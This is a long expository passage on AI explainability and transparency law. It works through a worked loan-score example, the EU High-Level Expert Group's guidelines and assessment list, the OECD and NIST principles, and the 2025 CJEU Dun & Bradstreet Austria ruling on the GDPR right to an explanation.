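# Explanation and Understanding as Transparency Requirements for AI, and When Traceability, Auditability and Communication Can Replace Them

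## What it means to explain an AI output and to understand it

Laws, technical standards and ethical guidelines that require an AI system to be transparent may require explanation, understanding or both. An explanation is an account, given to someone, of why a system produced a particular output, such as a refused loan or a reading of an X-ray. Understanding is a person's grasp of the system, shown by abilities such as predicting its output on a new case or noticing its mistakes. An explanation often doesn't lead to understanding, although many writers on AI use the words as if it always did. Some systems are also too complex for anyone to explain usefully. Some transparency rules therefore accept alternatives to explanation, such as records of what the system did, an examination by an outsider, or published information about how well the system works.

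Three parties may want an explanation, each for different reasons. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, the deployer uses it, and the affected person is the one its output concerns. In consumer credit, these could be a software company, the bank that buys its scoring product, and someone applying for a car loan.

### A loan score

Take a lender that scores every applicant with one short rule:

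score = 500 + 3 × income (in thousands of euros) + 10 × years at current address − 40 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 620. An applicant with an income of 40, two years at the address and one missed payment scores 500 + 120 + 20 − 40 = 600. The lender refuses, and the applicant asks why.

The lender could answer with the contribution of each input. Income added 120 points, the address added 20 and the missed payment took away 40. This is an input attribution, a method that gives each input a share of the responsibility for one output. The shares depend on where the counting starts. Counted from zero, income looks like this applicant's great strength. But suppose the typical applicant earns 45, has spent five years at one address and has never missed a payment, which makes 685. Against that person, our applicant loses 15 points on income, 30 on the address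 and 40 on the missed payment, so income now counts as a weakness. Both lists are arithmetically correct. (The Shapley calculation, a common way to work out such shares for complicated models, needs a starting point too.)

The lender could also give a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ for the output to change. With no missed payment, the applicant would have scored 640 and got the loan. An income of 47 would also have been enough, with a score of 621, as would two more years at the address, with a score of exactly 620. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions under European data protection law in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of their article, its attraction is that it gives the minimum conditions for a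 different decision without describing the algorithm's full logic. That suits an applicant who mainly wants to know what to do next, and a lender that wants to keep its formula private. How much the applicant gains depends on which counterfactual the lender picks, because an applicant can't undo a missed payment but can wait until they have spent two more years at the address.

Or the lender could simply hand over the full rule.

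All three answers are true, but they differ in what the applicant can do afterwards. For example, anyone who knows the rule can work out whether the lender would approve someone with an income of 50, two years at the address and two missed payments. The score would be 500 + 150 + 20 − 80 = 590, so the lender would refuse. An applicant who has heard only that a clean payment record would have meant 640 points can't work this out. They can infer that the missed payment lowered their score by 40 points, but not how many points an extra ten thousand euros of income would add.

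With some guesswork, the applicant can get further using the list of contributions. If 40 thousand euros brought 120 points, the applicant might guess that each thousand brings three, and that a second missed payment deducts as many points as the first. Those guesses again give 590, but they could be wrong. The lender might deduct 40 points for the first missed payment and nothing for any later one. Our applicant would still score 600, with the same contributions and the same three counterfactuals, but the new person would score 630 and get the loan. More generally, Sheh and Monteath (2026) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that infinitely many explanations fit a single decision, just as infinitely many functions pass through a single data point. They also distinguish explanations of which attributes a system used from explanations of how it used them, and observe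 that some parts of the machine-learning community consider only which attributes mattered to a particular decision.

### When the formula stops helping

Handing over the rule works because the rule has three inputs and only adds and subtracts. A missed payment subtracts 40 points for every applicant. Few of the systems that worry regulators are this simple.

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) describes the usual alternative, a deep neural network. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the signals that reach it and, if the sum is high enough, passes a signal on. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them whenever the network gets an example wrong. Large networks have hundreds of billions of connections. The programmers know how a unit works, how the units connect and how the training ran,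 but in some sense they still don't know why the network does what it does.

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a learned model of this kind, with millions of weights (the model's parameters). A missed payment no longer lowers every applicant's score by the same amount. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that the effect of changing one input in a non-linear system depends on the values of all the others, so a missed payment might lower one applicant's score by 60 points and another's by four. The lender can publish every weight, and an applicant with a computer can repeat the calculation and arrive at the same refusal, but will know no more about the reason for it than before. Sheh and Monteath treat such a printout as the limiting case of a true explanation. It comes from the process that made the decision, but it is useless for all but trivial problems.

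Size alone can have this effect, even without a neural network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) circulated a draft on explainable AI that counted regressions as self-explanatory. Regressions are weighted sums, much like the loan score. In response, Rachel Haga of the Institute for Defense Analyses asked about a regression with thousands of variables. One can state exactly how much each variable counts, but it is doubtful that this helps anyone understand the model.

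A black box, in the strict sense, is a system for which nobody can say why it produced a given output, even with full access to its code. People also use the phrase for systems that are merely secret, which causes much confusion. Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* helps by separating three sources of opacity that call for different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. A company or a state keeps a system's workings to itself, as the owners of the COMPAS sentencing software did in an example Fleisher gives. If the lender hides its three-input rule, a court order or a statute can end the opacity. Lack of expertise requires a different remedy. An applicant who has never read a formula gains little from disclosure, but a plain-language account would help, as would an adviser who can read the formula for them. Complexity remains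 even after the lender has published everything and the applicant has hired an expert. Finding out what each part of a network responds to may not help either, because, as Fleisher notes, the features a network tracks may themselves look inscrutable or gerrymandered to people.

Engineers usually explain a complex model post hoc, using a separate method after the fact instead of reading the explanation off the model itself. One well-known method is LIME. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many copies of the application with small changes, such as a different salary or debt, and runs each through the original model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. The weights in this sum are the explanation. The sum works like the loan score above, but only approximates the model for applications close to this one.

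Whether the stand-in matches the original is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation fits what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be easy to read. If the lender wrote to our applicant that too many credit cards had caused the refusal, the letter would be short and clear but false, because credit cards are not part of the rule. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) therefore conclude in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that tests of understanding need more evidence than a person finding an explanation clear or feeling confident after reading it.

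### Explanations that nobody grasps

Philosophers and standards bodies disagree about whether a printout of ten million weights counts as an explanation. The answer affects what a legal duty to explain would require.

The printout is not an explanation under most official and technical definitions, including the two below, because they require that it help a person understand. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the two main international standards organisations, defines explainability as a property of a system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a person's understanding of something, in a context and for a goal.

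Fleisher develops this approach philosophically, defining the other notions in terms of understanding. A model is transparent, or equivalently interpretable, to a person if they can understand it well enough. It is explainable to a person if it comes with a method whose output enables them to understand why the system decided as it did. A person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation of it and can exploit and manipulate the causal information it contains. Merely feeling that one understands does not count. On this account, the loan score is transparent to an accountant but may be opaque to an applicant. All three of Burrell's sources of opacity are cases in which a person is not in a position to understand the model.

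Fleisher uses the account to defend post-hoc methods against the charge that they only rationalise. Critics argue that a stand-in cannot explain the original model if it computes something different and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher replies that science often works with false models. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, yet students who learn it come to understand why objects fall. The comparison works for an engineer who wants to know roughly how a model behaves, but less well for the refused applicant. People are also owed a normative explanation, meaning the reasons that are supposed to justify how someone treated them, and Fleisher accepts that these reasons must be true of the decision in question. A stand-in that is right about nineteen applicants in twenty does not meet this requirement for the twentieth, because it gives that applicant a false reason.

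Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separates understanding a model from understanding one of its decisions, and argues that the second requires some of the first. In Páez's example, a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but cannot say what a volcanic eruption on the scale of Krakatoa would do to temperatures, because they have no picture of how the atmosphere works. What-if questions like this one test understanding, and knowing a single cause is not enough to answer them. Likewise, the applicant with the single counterfactual can name something that would have changed the decision, but cannot say what happens to anyone else. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez says the method that Wachter and colleagues proposed shows how to change an output without showing why it changes. This criticism might not trouble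 them much, because in a passage Páez quotes, they say they want explanations to help people act "rather than merely understand".

Páez goes further and doubts that people can understand a model by trying out different inputs, since this yields only generalisations from limited evidence. This seems too strict for the three-input score. A person who can see the scores and knows that the rule only adds and subtracts can recover the whole rule from four well-chosen trials. But this person already knows the model's form, which rather supports Páez's main point, and no such shortcut exists for a neural network.

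Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue by contrast that an explanation can be correct even if nobody understands it. As they put it, "you can explain things you cannot understand". Their example is an 18-layer network, trained on 41,479 images, that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. In testing it agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time across four categories, and in a clinic 90% of the time. They argue that one can explain any of its classifications by listing the weights of every node, the connections and the numbers that encode the image, and then deducing the output. This fits a long-standing account of explanation in the philosophy of science, as a valid deduction from general laws and particular facts. Extra premises make a deduction harder to follow but not invalid, so complexity makes an output harder to understand without making it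 less explainable.

Páez has replied that weights are not laws, because a law is general and a list of weights is a long conjunction of particular facts about one artefact. Páez also objects that nobody can connect the weights with the original inputs in a way that makes sense, and that nobody can verify which weights a network is using, so nobody can know that the supposed explanation is true. The last objection looks weak, because whoever runs the model has its weights in a file and can read them, even though many other sets would work equally well. But nobody can say what the numbers mean, and Erasmus and colleagues would agree with that.

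The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but a legislator has to choose one. If "explain" means what Erasmus and colleagues mean by it, a lender could meet a duty to explain by posting a file of weights, which no legislator wants. If it means what ISO/IEC means, whether a letter counts as an explanation depends on who reads it, so the lender cannot be sure beforehand that it has complied. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), the finished version of the NIST draft, avoids the choice by splitting the demand. A system should deliver evidence or reasons for its outputs; the intended recipients should be able to understand them; and they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. (The fourth principle is that a system should operate only within the limits of its design.) Of the first three, the file of weights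 fails only the second, and the letter about credit cards fails only the third. This split is a reasonable model for a transparency rule, since it forces the drafter to specify which failure the rule is meant to prevent.

Few drafters have been so careful, and they can get little help from the scholarly literature. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) warned in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* that authors often use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. They later had to add notes to their own chapter because they had applied another paper's definition of interpretability to explainability and had swapped the same two terms in a diagram from a third paper.

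### Records, audits and published information

In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI put all of this under one principle, explicability, which requires transparent processes, openly communicated capabilities, and decisions explained as far as possible. For black boxes, the group named three other measures: traceability, auditability and transparent communication about the system's capabilities. Each helps answer a different question.

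An AI output is traceable if people can use records to reconstruct which data, model version and steps led to it. For example, the records might show that on a given day, version 4 of the model received the values 40, 2 and 1 and returned 600.

A system is auditable if conditions such as access, records and independence let an outside party examine it and judge whether it meets a standard. For example, an auditor might check whether a lender refuses women more often than men with the same repayment history.

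Transparent communication means telling users and the public what a system is for, what it can do, and where and how often it fails, so that they know what to expect. For example, a lender might announce that four in a hundred approved borrowers default and that its credit score is unreliable for people who recently arrived in the country.

None of these gives our applicant the reason for the refusal. How much that matters depends on what went wrong. If the lender's database wrongly lists a missed payment, the record showing the false 1 helps more than any account of how the model weighs missed payments, and it is just as useful when the model is a black box. If the data are right but the model treats a whole group unfairly, an auditor with ten thousand decisions might discover this, while an applicant with a flawless explanation of one refusal might never find out. But if the data are correct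 and the lender is fair, neither the log nor the audit will help an applicant decide whether to wait two years or look for a better-paid job.

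## The European expert group's guidelines: explain where possible, otherwise trace, audit and communicate

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it for one document on ethics and another on policy and investment. Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the ethics guidelines took nine months. Among the group's 52 members, Loi (2019), in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, counted 24 from business, 17 from universities, 5 from civil society and 6 others. Loi was writing for AlgorithmWatch, which examines automated decision-making, and for members of a Swiss research task force on big data.

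The guidelines are not binding. They matter because, in one short passage, the group asks providers to explain decisions where they can and otherwise to offer records, audits and published information.

### How the exception for black boxes got in

The High-Level Expert Group on AI released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation on 18 December 2018. The draft's principle of explicability made no exception for cases where explanation was not possible. The group had borrowed the word "explicability" from an earlier project, AI4People, to cover both intelligibility and explainability. The draft required AI systems to be auditable, comprehensible and intelligible to people with different levels of expertise, and it allowed anyone to ask for evidence of the parameters and instructions behind a decision.

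About ten pages later, in the chapter on methods, the group concedes that it is hard to give clear reasons for what a neural network does, because the parameters it learns in training are difficult to relate to its results. The group calls this an open challenge. In the same paragraph, it insists that a system can be trustworthy only if people can understand why it behaved as it did. Together, these statements imply that nobody could yet build a trustworthy neural network, which the group is unlikely to have intended.

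In the same chapter, the group suggested the start of a solution, which was for AI systems to document their decisions and the whole process behind them. It observed that such records cannot always show why a system reached a decision, but they can show how the decision came about, which helps people work out what went wrong.

During the consultation, Loi objected that if every AI system must be traceable and auditable, and many systems are neural networks or other black boxes, then most current AI development could be "a dead end". But a lender can log a neural network's version, inputs and outputs as easily as those of a three-line formula. The objection is stronger against the demand to document the whole process, if that includes what happens inside the network.

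Loi's other objections are harder to dismiss. Keeping all the data may violate the privacy of the people they describe. Opening a system to inspection may expose trade secrets, and applicants who understand its logic may game it at the expense of those who don't. Loi also warned that accountability is pointless unless a society has people with the information, skills, motivation and time to check AI systems. This applies to all three substitutes. A refused applicant can do no more with a server log than with a list of weights, so somebody else has to check the system.

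According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the group revised its draft after the consultation and meetings with Member State representatives, and delivered it in March 2019. It published the final guidelines on 8 April. The group had moved the admission about neural networks from the methods chapter into the principle itself. Records and audits, previously good practice for everyone, had become what a provider offers when it cannot give an explanation. Loi's comment may have prompted the change, although the group's draft already contained all the parts.

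### The passage, clause by clause

The final principle requires transparent processes, open communication about what a system is for and can do, and decisions that are explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The qualification applies only to explaining decisions. For example, a lender must always disclose the purpose and capabilities of its credit score, but may sometimes be unable to give the reason for a refusal. The group wants reasons because people cannot properly contest a decision without them.

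Whether a decision can be explained depends on the model. If the lender replaces its three-input formula with a network of millions of weights, it may truthfully report that it can't explain a refusal it could have explained with the formula.

The group then admits that it is not always possible to explain why a model generated an output "and what combination of input factors contributed to that". It calls the cases where this is impossible black boxes. The word "combination" is well chosen, because a network's inputs interact and a list of separate contributions leaves out the interactions. But a post-hoc method such as LIME will produce such a list for practically any model. If any list counts as an explanation, providers can nearly always give one, and the exception almost never applies. The exception may cover most large neural networks if the list has to be faithful to the model. The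 group set no standard for explanations, so whether a system is a black box depends on what its provider accepts as one.

For black boxes, "other explicability measures" such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication "may be required". The group does not specify who would require them, or whether a provider needs all three. These substitutes add little to what the group already expects of everybody. Open communication about capabilities is part of the principle of explicability for every system, and the guidelines' general requirements already include traceability, under transparency, and auditability, under accountability. So a lender with a simple score should keep logs, allow audits, publish information about the score and explain its refusals. A lender with a black box should do the same without the explanations, and it takes on no extra duty in exchange. The group does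 say that black boxes need "special attention", which could be read as a call for better logs and stricter audits, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

A provider may use the substitutes only if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. Only this condition could stop somebody from using a black box, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the exception. In the draft, the group had counted a right to appeal AI decisions or have them reviewed as part of respect for the rule of law. If people need an explanation to contest a decision, as the group also believes, then a black box threatens this right, and the condition fails in exactly the cases the exception was written for. To avoid this conflict, the group would have to accept that people can sometimes contest a decision without an explanation, as a loan applicant can when the lender's database wrongly lists a missed payment.

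Finally, the group makes the need for explicability depend on the context and on how severe the consequences would be if the output were wrong. It contrasts inaccurate shopping recommendations with a system that evaluates whether a convicted offender should get parole. This scaling is sensible, but it considers only errors, and a loan applicant who was rightly refused may still want to know what to change. The group also sets no level of harm above which a provider must stop using a system it cannot explain.

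The passage also leaves open who decides that an explanation is impossible. In practice the provider decides, and it has an interest in the answer, because explaining takes work and may reveal secrets. An outsider could at least ask the provider to show which simpler models it had tried. The group came close to this in the pilot assessment list that it attached to the 2019 guidelines, where it asked developers whether they had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. (How often a simpler model would do just as well is a dispute that returns with American credit decisions.)

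### The 2020 assessment list

Organisations tried out the pilot list in the second half of 2019, and the group interviewed fifty of them. The resulting *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI published in July 2020, is for organisations that want to assess themselves. It repeats the passage on black boxes almost word for word, with small but important changes.

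| 2019 guidelines | 2020 assessment list | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions must be "explainable to" those affected | Decisions must be "explained to and understood by" those affected | The provider has to explain, and the person has to grasp it |
| "other explicability measures" | "other explainability measures" | Logs and audits now count as forms of explainability |
| Severity of the consequences of a wrong output | Severity of those consequences "to human life" | Read literally, a refused loan hardly counts |
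| Pilot question about the simplest possible model | No such question | Developers need not show that they needed a black box |

"Explained to and understood by" is a demanding phrase, even qualified by "to the extent possible", because it requires understanding as well as explanation. A lender that sends a correct letter the applicant can't follow has met only half of the requirement.

The questions that should check this are much weaker. The group asks developers whether they explained the system's decisions to users, and whether they continuously survey users on their understanding of those decisions. The group's glossary defines a "user" as somebody who uses, supports or maintains the product, such as a system administrator, and a "subject" as a person whom the system affects, such as our loan applicant. A bank could therefore answer yes to both questions by explaining its score to its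 loan officers and surveying them every month, even if it never gave an applicant a reason. This looks like an oversight, since the group had named the affected people a few lines earlier, but an organisation that works through the list question by question will not notice it.

A survey is also a poor test because it measures only whether people feel they understand. The bank would learn more by giving its loan officers ten new applications and asking which ones the system will refuse. Neither question concerns whether the explanation is true, so the false letter about credit cards would pass both if its readers found it clear.

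The glossary does little to clarify its terms. The High-Level Expert Group on AI defines explainability as a feature of systems that are intelligible to non-experts, and calls a system intelligible if its operations can be explained to a non-expert without technical language. It defines interpretability as "the concept of comprehensibility, explainability, or understandability". The transparency section refers readers to a glossary entry on explicability that does not exist.

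On traceability the group is far more concrete. It asks developers:

- whether they can trace back which data the system used for a certain decision;
- whether they can trace back which model or rules led to it;
- whether they adequately log the system's decisions;
- whether they continuously assess the quality of its inputs and outputs.

On auditability, the group asks whether independent third parties can audit the system and whether developers have set up mechanisms that make an audit easier, such as records of the development process, the sources of the training data and the system's outcomes and impacts. On communication, it asks whether developers tell users about the system's purpose, criteria and limitations, including its error rates.

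A bank can answer most of these questions from its records. If those records show which version of the model scored an application and on what data, the bank can answer yes to the first two and prove it. That is an advantage over asking what people understand. But the answers establish only that somebody could investigate. A system passes if independent auditors can examine it, even if none of them ever has.

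The list also shows how an organisation might check the condition about fundamental rights. The group recommends an impact assessment beforehand and offers sample questions about discrimination, children's rights, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. None of these questions is about a person's ability to contest a decision. Redress appears much later, under accountability, in a question about applications that can harm individuals, so an organisation would have to make its own connection between redress and the rights assessment.

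### "Explain" and "understand" in other documents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a similar principle with different exceptions. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, those who develop or operate AI should provide plain information about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful", so that the people affected can understand it. In its commentary, the OECD defines explainability as enabling these people to understand how the outcome came about, so a text that helps nobody understand this does not make a system explainable. The OECD does not expect companies to publish their source code as a rule, partly because code may be too complex to help.

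"Feasible" gives providers more latitude than it seems to. The OECD mentions that a system may become less accurate if its makers reduce its variables to a number people can follow, that explanations may endanger privacy and security, and that the costs may weigh heavily on small companies. An explanation can thus be possible but too expensive. "Useful" also excuses a provider that could explain but thinks the explanation wouldn't help. That reasoning makes sense for source code, but it is dangerous for a refused loan, at least if the lender decides what would be useful to the applicant.

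The OECD drafted better than the European group in one respect. It asks separately for information that enables people to challenge an output that harms them, without the qualifier "where feasible and useful". The applicant with the false entry in the database could rely on this even if the model were a complete black box. Unfortunately, the commentary undoes this separation by treating information for a challenge as part of explainability.

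The US standards institute NIST sets three separate requirements in its principles of explainable AI: a system must give reasons, the recipients must understand them, and the reasons must be correct. The same output may therefore need one explanation for an engineer and another for an applicant. The European list includes a question about giving reasons and a survey about understanding them, but nothing about whether the reasons are correct.

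Developers blur the terms too. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence about how their organisations come to trust software that is built with generative AI or contains it. From the interviews they derived eight dimensions on which organisations differ, each with five levels. One is "Traceability & Comprehensibility". They define traceability as whether people can reconstruct and understand a system's decisions, and comprehensibility as whether anyone still understands what the whole system does as AI-generated parts accumulate. They merge the two because both depend on an organisation's ability to know what the system does and explain it.

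Their own interviews suggest that a team can have traceability without understanding, or the reverse. An engineering lead at a bank complained that colleagues copied AI-generated content into their work without recording where it came from. This is a failure of traceability, and it can happen even when people understand the content. A practitioner in financial analytics worried about generated code that seems to work but that nobody can validate or maintain. Version control would show when each line was added and which tool wrote it, but that would not help the team understand the code. If both are rated on a single level, a company with excellent logs and engineers who don't understand the code could receive the same score as one with the opposite problem.

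Bosch and colleagues are also concerned with what the builders understand, but the people affected by a system may be no better off when its builders understand it. One interviewee develops software that plans the work of airline crews. He said that about 10,000 crew members look at the resulting plans and wonder "why didn't I get that". Airlines have relied on such opaque optimisation for decades, and his approach to trust is to keep measuring the outcomes.

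### When a delivered text passes for understanding

Sending somebody a text is a different duty from making sure that they understand it, and the draft by the High-Level Expert Group on AI included an example of the two being confused. It observed that people on the internet "give consent without consideration". A website shows its privacy policy, the visitor clicks, and the company then acts as if the visitor had made an informed choice. The group therefore wanted entirely new ways of obtaining consent, at least where AI identifies people. Loi wondered whether one could measure how long people spend reading such policies, or give them short tests of what they know. The questions on explainability two years later included nothing like that.

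Explanations, like privacy policies, can satisfy a requirement without being understood. Suppose the bank sends every refused applicant a list of contributions produced by LIME, and a supervisor accepts this as proof that the applicants understand. Since the bank was able to give an explanation, the supervisor has no reason to ask for anything in its place. The applicants get a list they can't use, and the system escapes the closer examination that a black box is supposed to receive. The supervisor would have found the problem within minutes by asking a few applicants how another year at the same address would affect their chances.

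The opposite confusion, treating a promise to give accurate reasons as a promise that readers will understand them, is unfair to providers at first and bad for applicants later. A bank's compliance would then depend on each reader's schooling, patience and mood. If a survey measured that compliance, the bank could most easily improve its result by sending a shorter, friendlier letter, and the survey would not detect whether the letter was still accurate.

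There is still a decent case for tolerating the loose usage. In everyday speech, explaining something to a person often means that the person understood it, so the OECD's definition is not strange. A vague word can make agreement possible, and the expert group's 52 members, who came from companies, universities and campaign groups, had to agree on a text within months. In the draft, they called their work a starting point for discussion. Exact tests of understanding would also be absurd for many systems, such as those that recommend songs. The merger by Bosch and colleagues is practical for a manager, who will probably assign the same engineers to fix the logs and to work out what the code does.

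This is convincing for a document meant to make a development team think. A team that discusses both whether it has explained its system and whether anyone understands it will have addressed both issues, whatever it calls them. But loose terminology is no longer acceptable when an authority must rule on whether a provider has complied, as under the binding duties that the EU later adopted in its AI Act. The rule then needs to specify either what the provider has to hand over or what the recipient should be able to do with it.

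## A refused phone contract and the GDPR right to an explanation

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on what a company must tell someone rejected by its scoring system. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and gives people rights over how others use their data. The GDPR is binding and has no exception for black boxes, unlike the expert group's guidelines.

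### A score that did not fit the refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2025, began with a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile operator refused to conclude or extend the contract with a woman whom the judges call CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by a specialist company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

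D&B had told CK a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but D&B sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought D&B had done enough, so CK sued again, this time in Vienna's Administrative Court.

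More seriously, that court noticed that the score D&B had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while its actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not afford €10 a month. The explanation was short and easy to read, but it did not seem to describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what D&B would have to hand over at a minimum:

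- the personal data it had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

CK could have used these to recalculate her score, just as anyone can recalculate the three-input loan score. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether D&B had told the truth. But such a list might expose other people's data.

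In 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the Court of Justice. It asked how much D&B had to disclose, and whether the information had to enable CK to challenge the decision and verify what D&B told her. It also asked what should happen if a proper answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about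 the logic involved" in these decisions.

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting the regulation but do not create duties. Some scholars concluded that people had only a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general. They pointed out that legislators seemed to have deliberately dropped a right to an explanation of specific decisions from an earlier draft. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) argues that people do have a right to an explanation, because they can't contest a decision unless they understand it at least to some extent. France and Hungary avoided the dispute by writing a right to an explanation into their own laws.

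National courts also had to take sides. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required companies to disclose only how much each factor counts across all cases. Under that rule, a lender could tell our loan applicant that missed payments generally matter a lot, without saying that one missed payment had lowered this applicant's score by 40 points.

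CK faced a further difficulty because the company that scored her was not the one that refused her. The operator could say that it didn't know how the score worked, and D&B could say that it had decided nothing. The Court of Justice put an end to this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court had put CK's case on hold until that judgment, and the Vienna judges then kept their questions because it had not settled what an agency must explain.

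### What the Court required

The Court of Justice started by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "meaningful" information, the Dutch and Portuguese have a word for useful, the Romanian has one for relevant, and the German and English words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so the information has to meet all of them. For "logic", the Czech version has a word for procedure and the Polish has one for principles. The Court combined these too, so a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using somebody's data to reach a particular result.

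They then held that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which people can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. From this and from recital 71 they derived "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The ruling settled that the right exists, and it makes the Amsterdam approach hard to defend, since general weights don't explain an individual result.

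D&B could not have satisfied the Court by sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The English text of the judgment requires that the person can understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits the judgment, because a list of data does not explain what the company did with them.

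The Court of Justice's most important holding for black boxes is that the complexity of the operations does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. A lender that replaces its three-line formula with a neural network therefore has the same duty to its applicants under the GDPR as before. Under the expert group's guidelines, by contrast, a provider that could not explain its system could turn to traceability, auditability and transparent communication.

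The judges did suggest that a company using profiling like D&B's could comply by stating how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the judges said only that the Vienna court "could" find such a statement sufficient, so a company can't assume that any counterfactual will do.

On the mismatch between the score and the refusal, the Court held that CK could demand the profile D&B had actually made for the operator. If that profile differed from what D&B had told her, D&B also had to explain the difference.

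Finally, a company can't refuse to answer just by invoking trade secrets or other people's privacy. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore rules out the Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An independent authority or court can examine the formula even if CK never sees it. This review resembles an audit, but its purpose is to determine what explanation she gets, and it doesn't replace that explanation.

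### Understanding enough to contest

Erasmus and colleagues would have accepted D&B's formula and CK's data as an explanation of her score, even if she couldn't follow it. The Court of Justice would not accept them, at least if the formula was complex. The Court uses "explain" much as ISO/IEC does, to mean enabling a particular audience to understand. It also specifies what the understanding is for, which ISO/IEC leaves open, so one can judge an explanation by what CK could say against the decision after reading it.

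PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), a news report on draft guidance by the Dutch data protection authority, describes a Finnish case that shows how little this can take. A lender automatically rejected a man's loan application. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if Swedish had been his mother tongue. He could hardly change these facts, but they gave him a strong argument that he had been discriminated against. Páez's objection that a counterfactual doesn't show why the output changes matters less here, because the man needed to know that his sex changed the result but didn't need to see the calculation.

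A company can choose which counterfactuals to report. Suppose either a higher income or an address two streets away would have got CK her phone contract. If D&B mentions only the income, she won't learn that her address also mattered and that she might contest this. A company worried about lawsuits has good reason to report the variation least likely to lead to one, and the Court did not say which variations it must report. A national court could require the company to name every factor that would have changed the result on its own, but for a model with hundreds of inputs, that list might no longer be concise.

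The Court did not require proof that the individual customer understood. "Concise" and "intelligible" describe a text, which a judge can assess by reading it. But judges regularly read difficult documents, so they may overestimate how much a customer will understand from a letter.

An explanation must also be true, because the company has to describe what it "actually applied", but CK cannot check this herself. The Court left verification to authorities and courts, and the procedure for protected information starts only when a company claims protection. If a company claims no secrets and sends a clear but false letter, the customer will usually believe it. CK found out because her excellent score obviously contradicted the refusal. Metikoš (2025), who studies the right to an explanation, called the judgment a "Pyrrhic victory" for contesting AI decisions. The time it took would support that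 view, since the Court ruled more than five years after CK had won a final decision in Austria, and even then it only told the Vienna court how to read the law.

### Legal experts judge the technical methods

The judgment leaves companies unsure whether the methods engineers already use would produce a sufficient explanation. State and colleagues had put a similar question to legal experts in a study they designed before the ruling, while the AI Act was still a draft.

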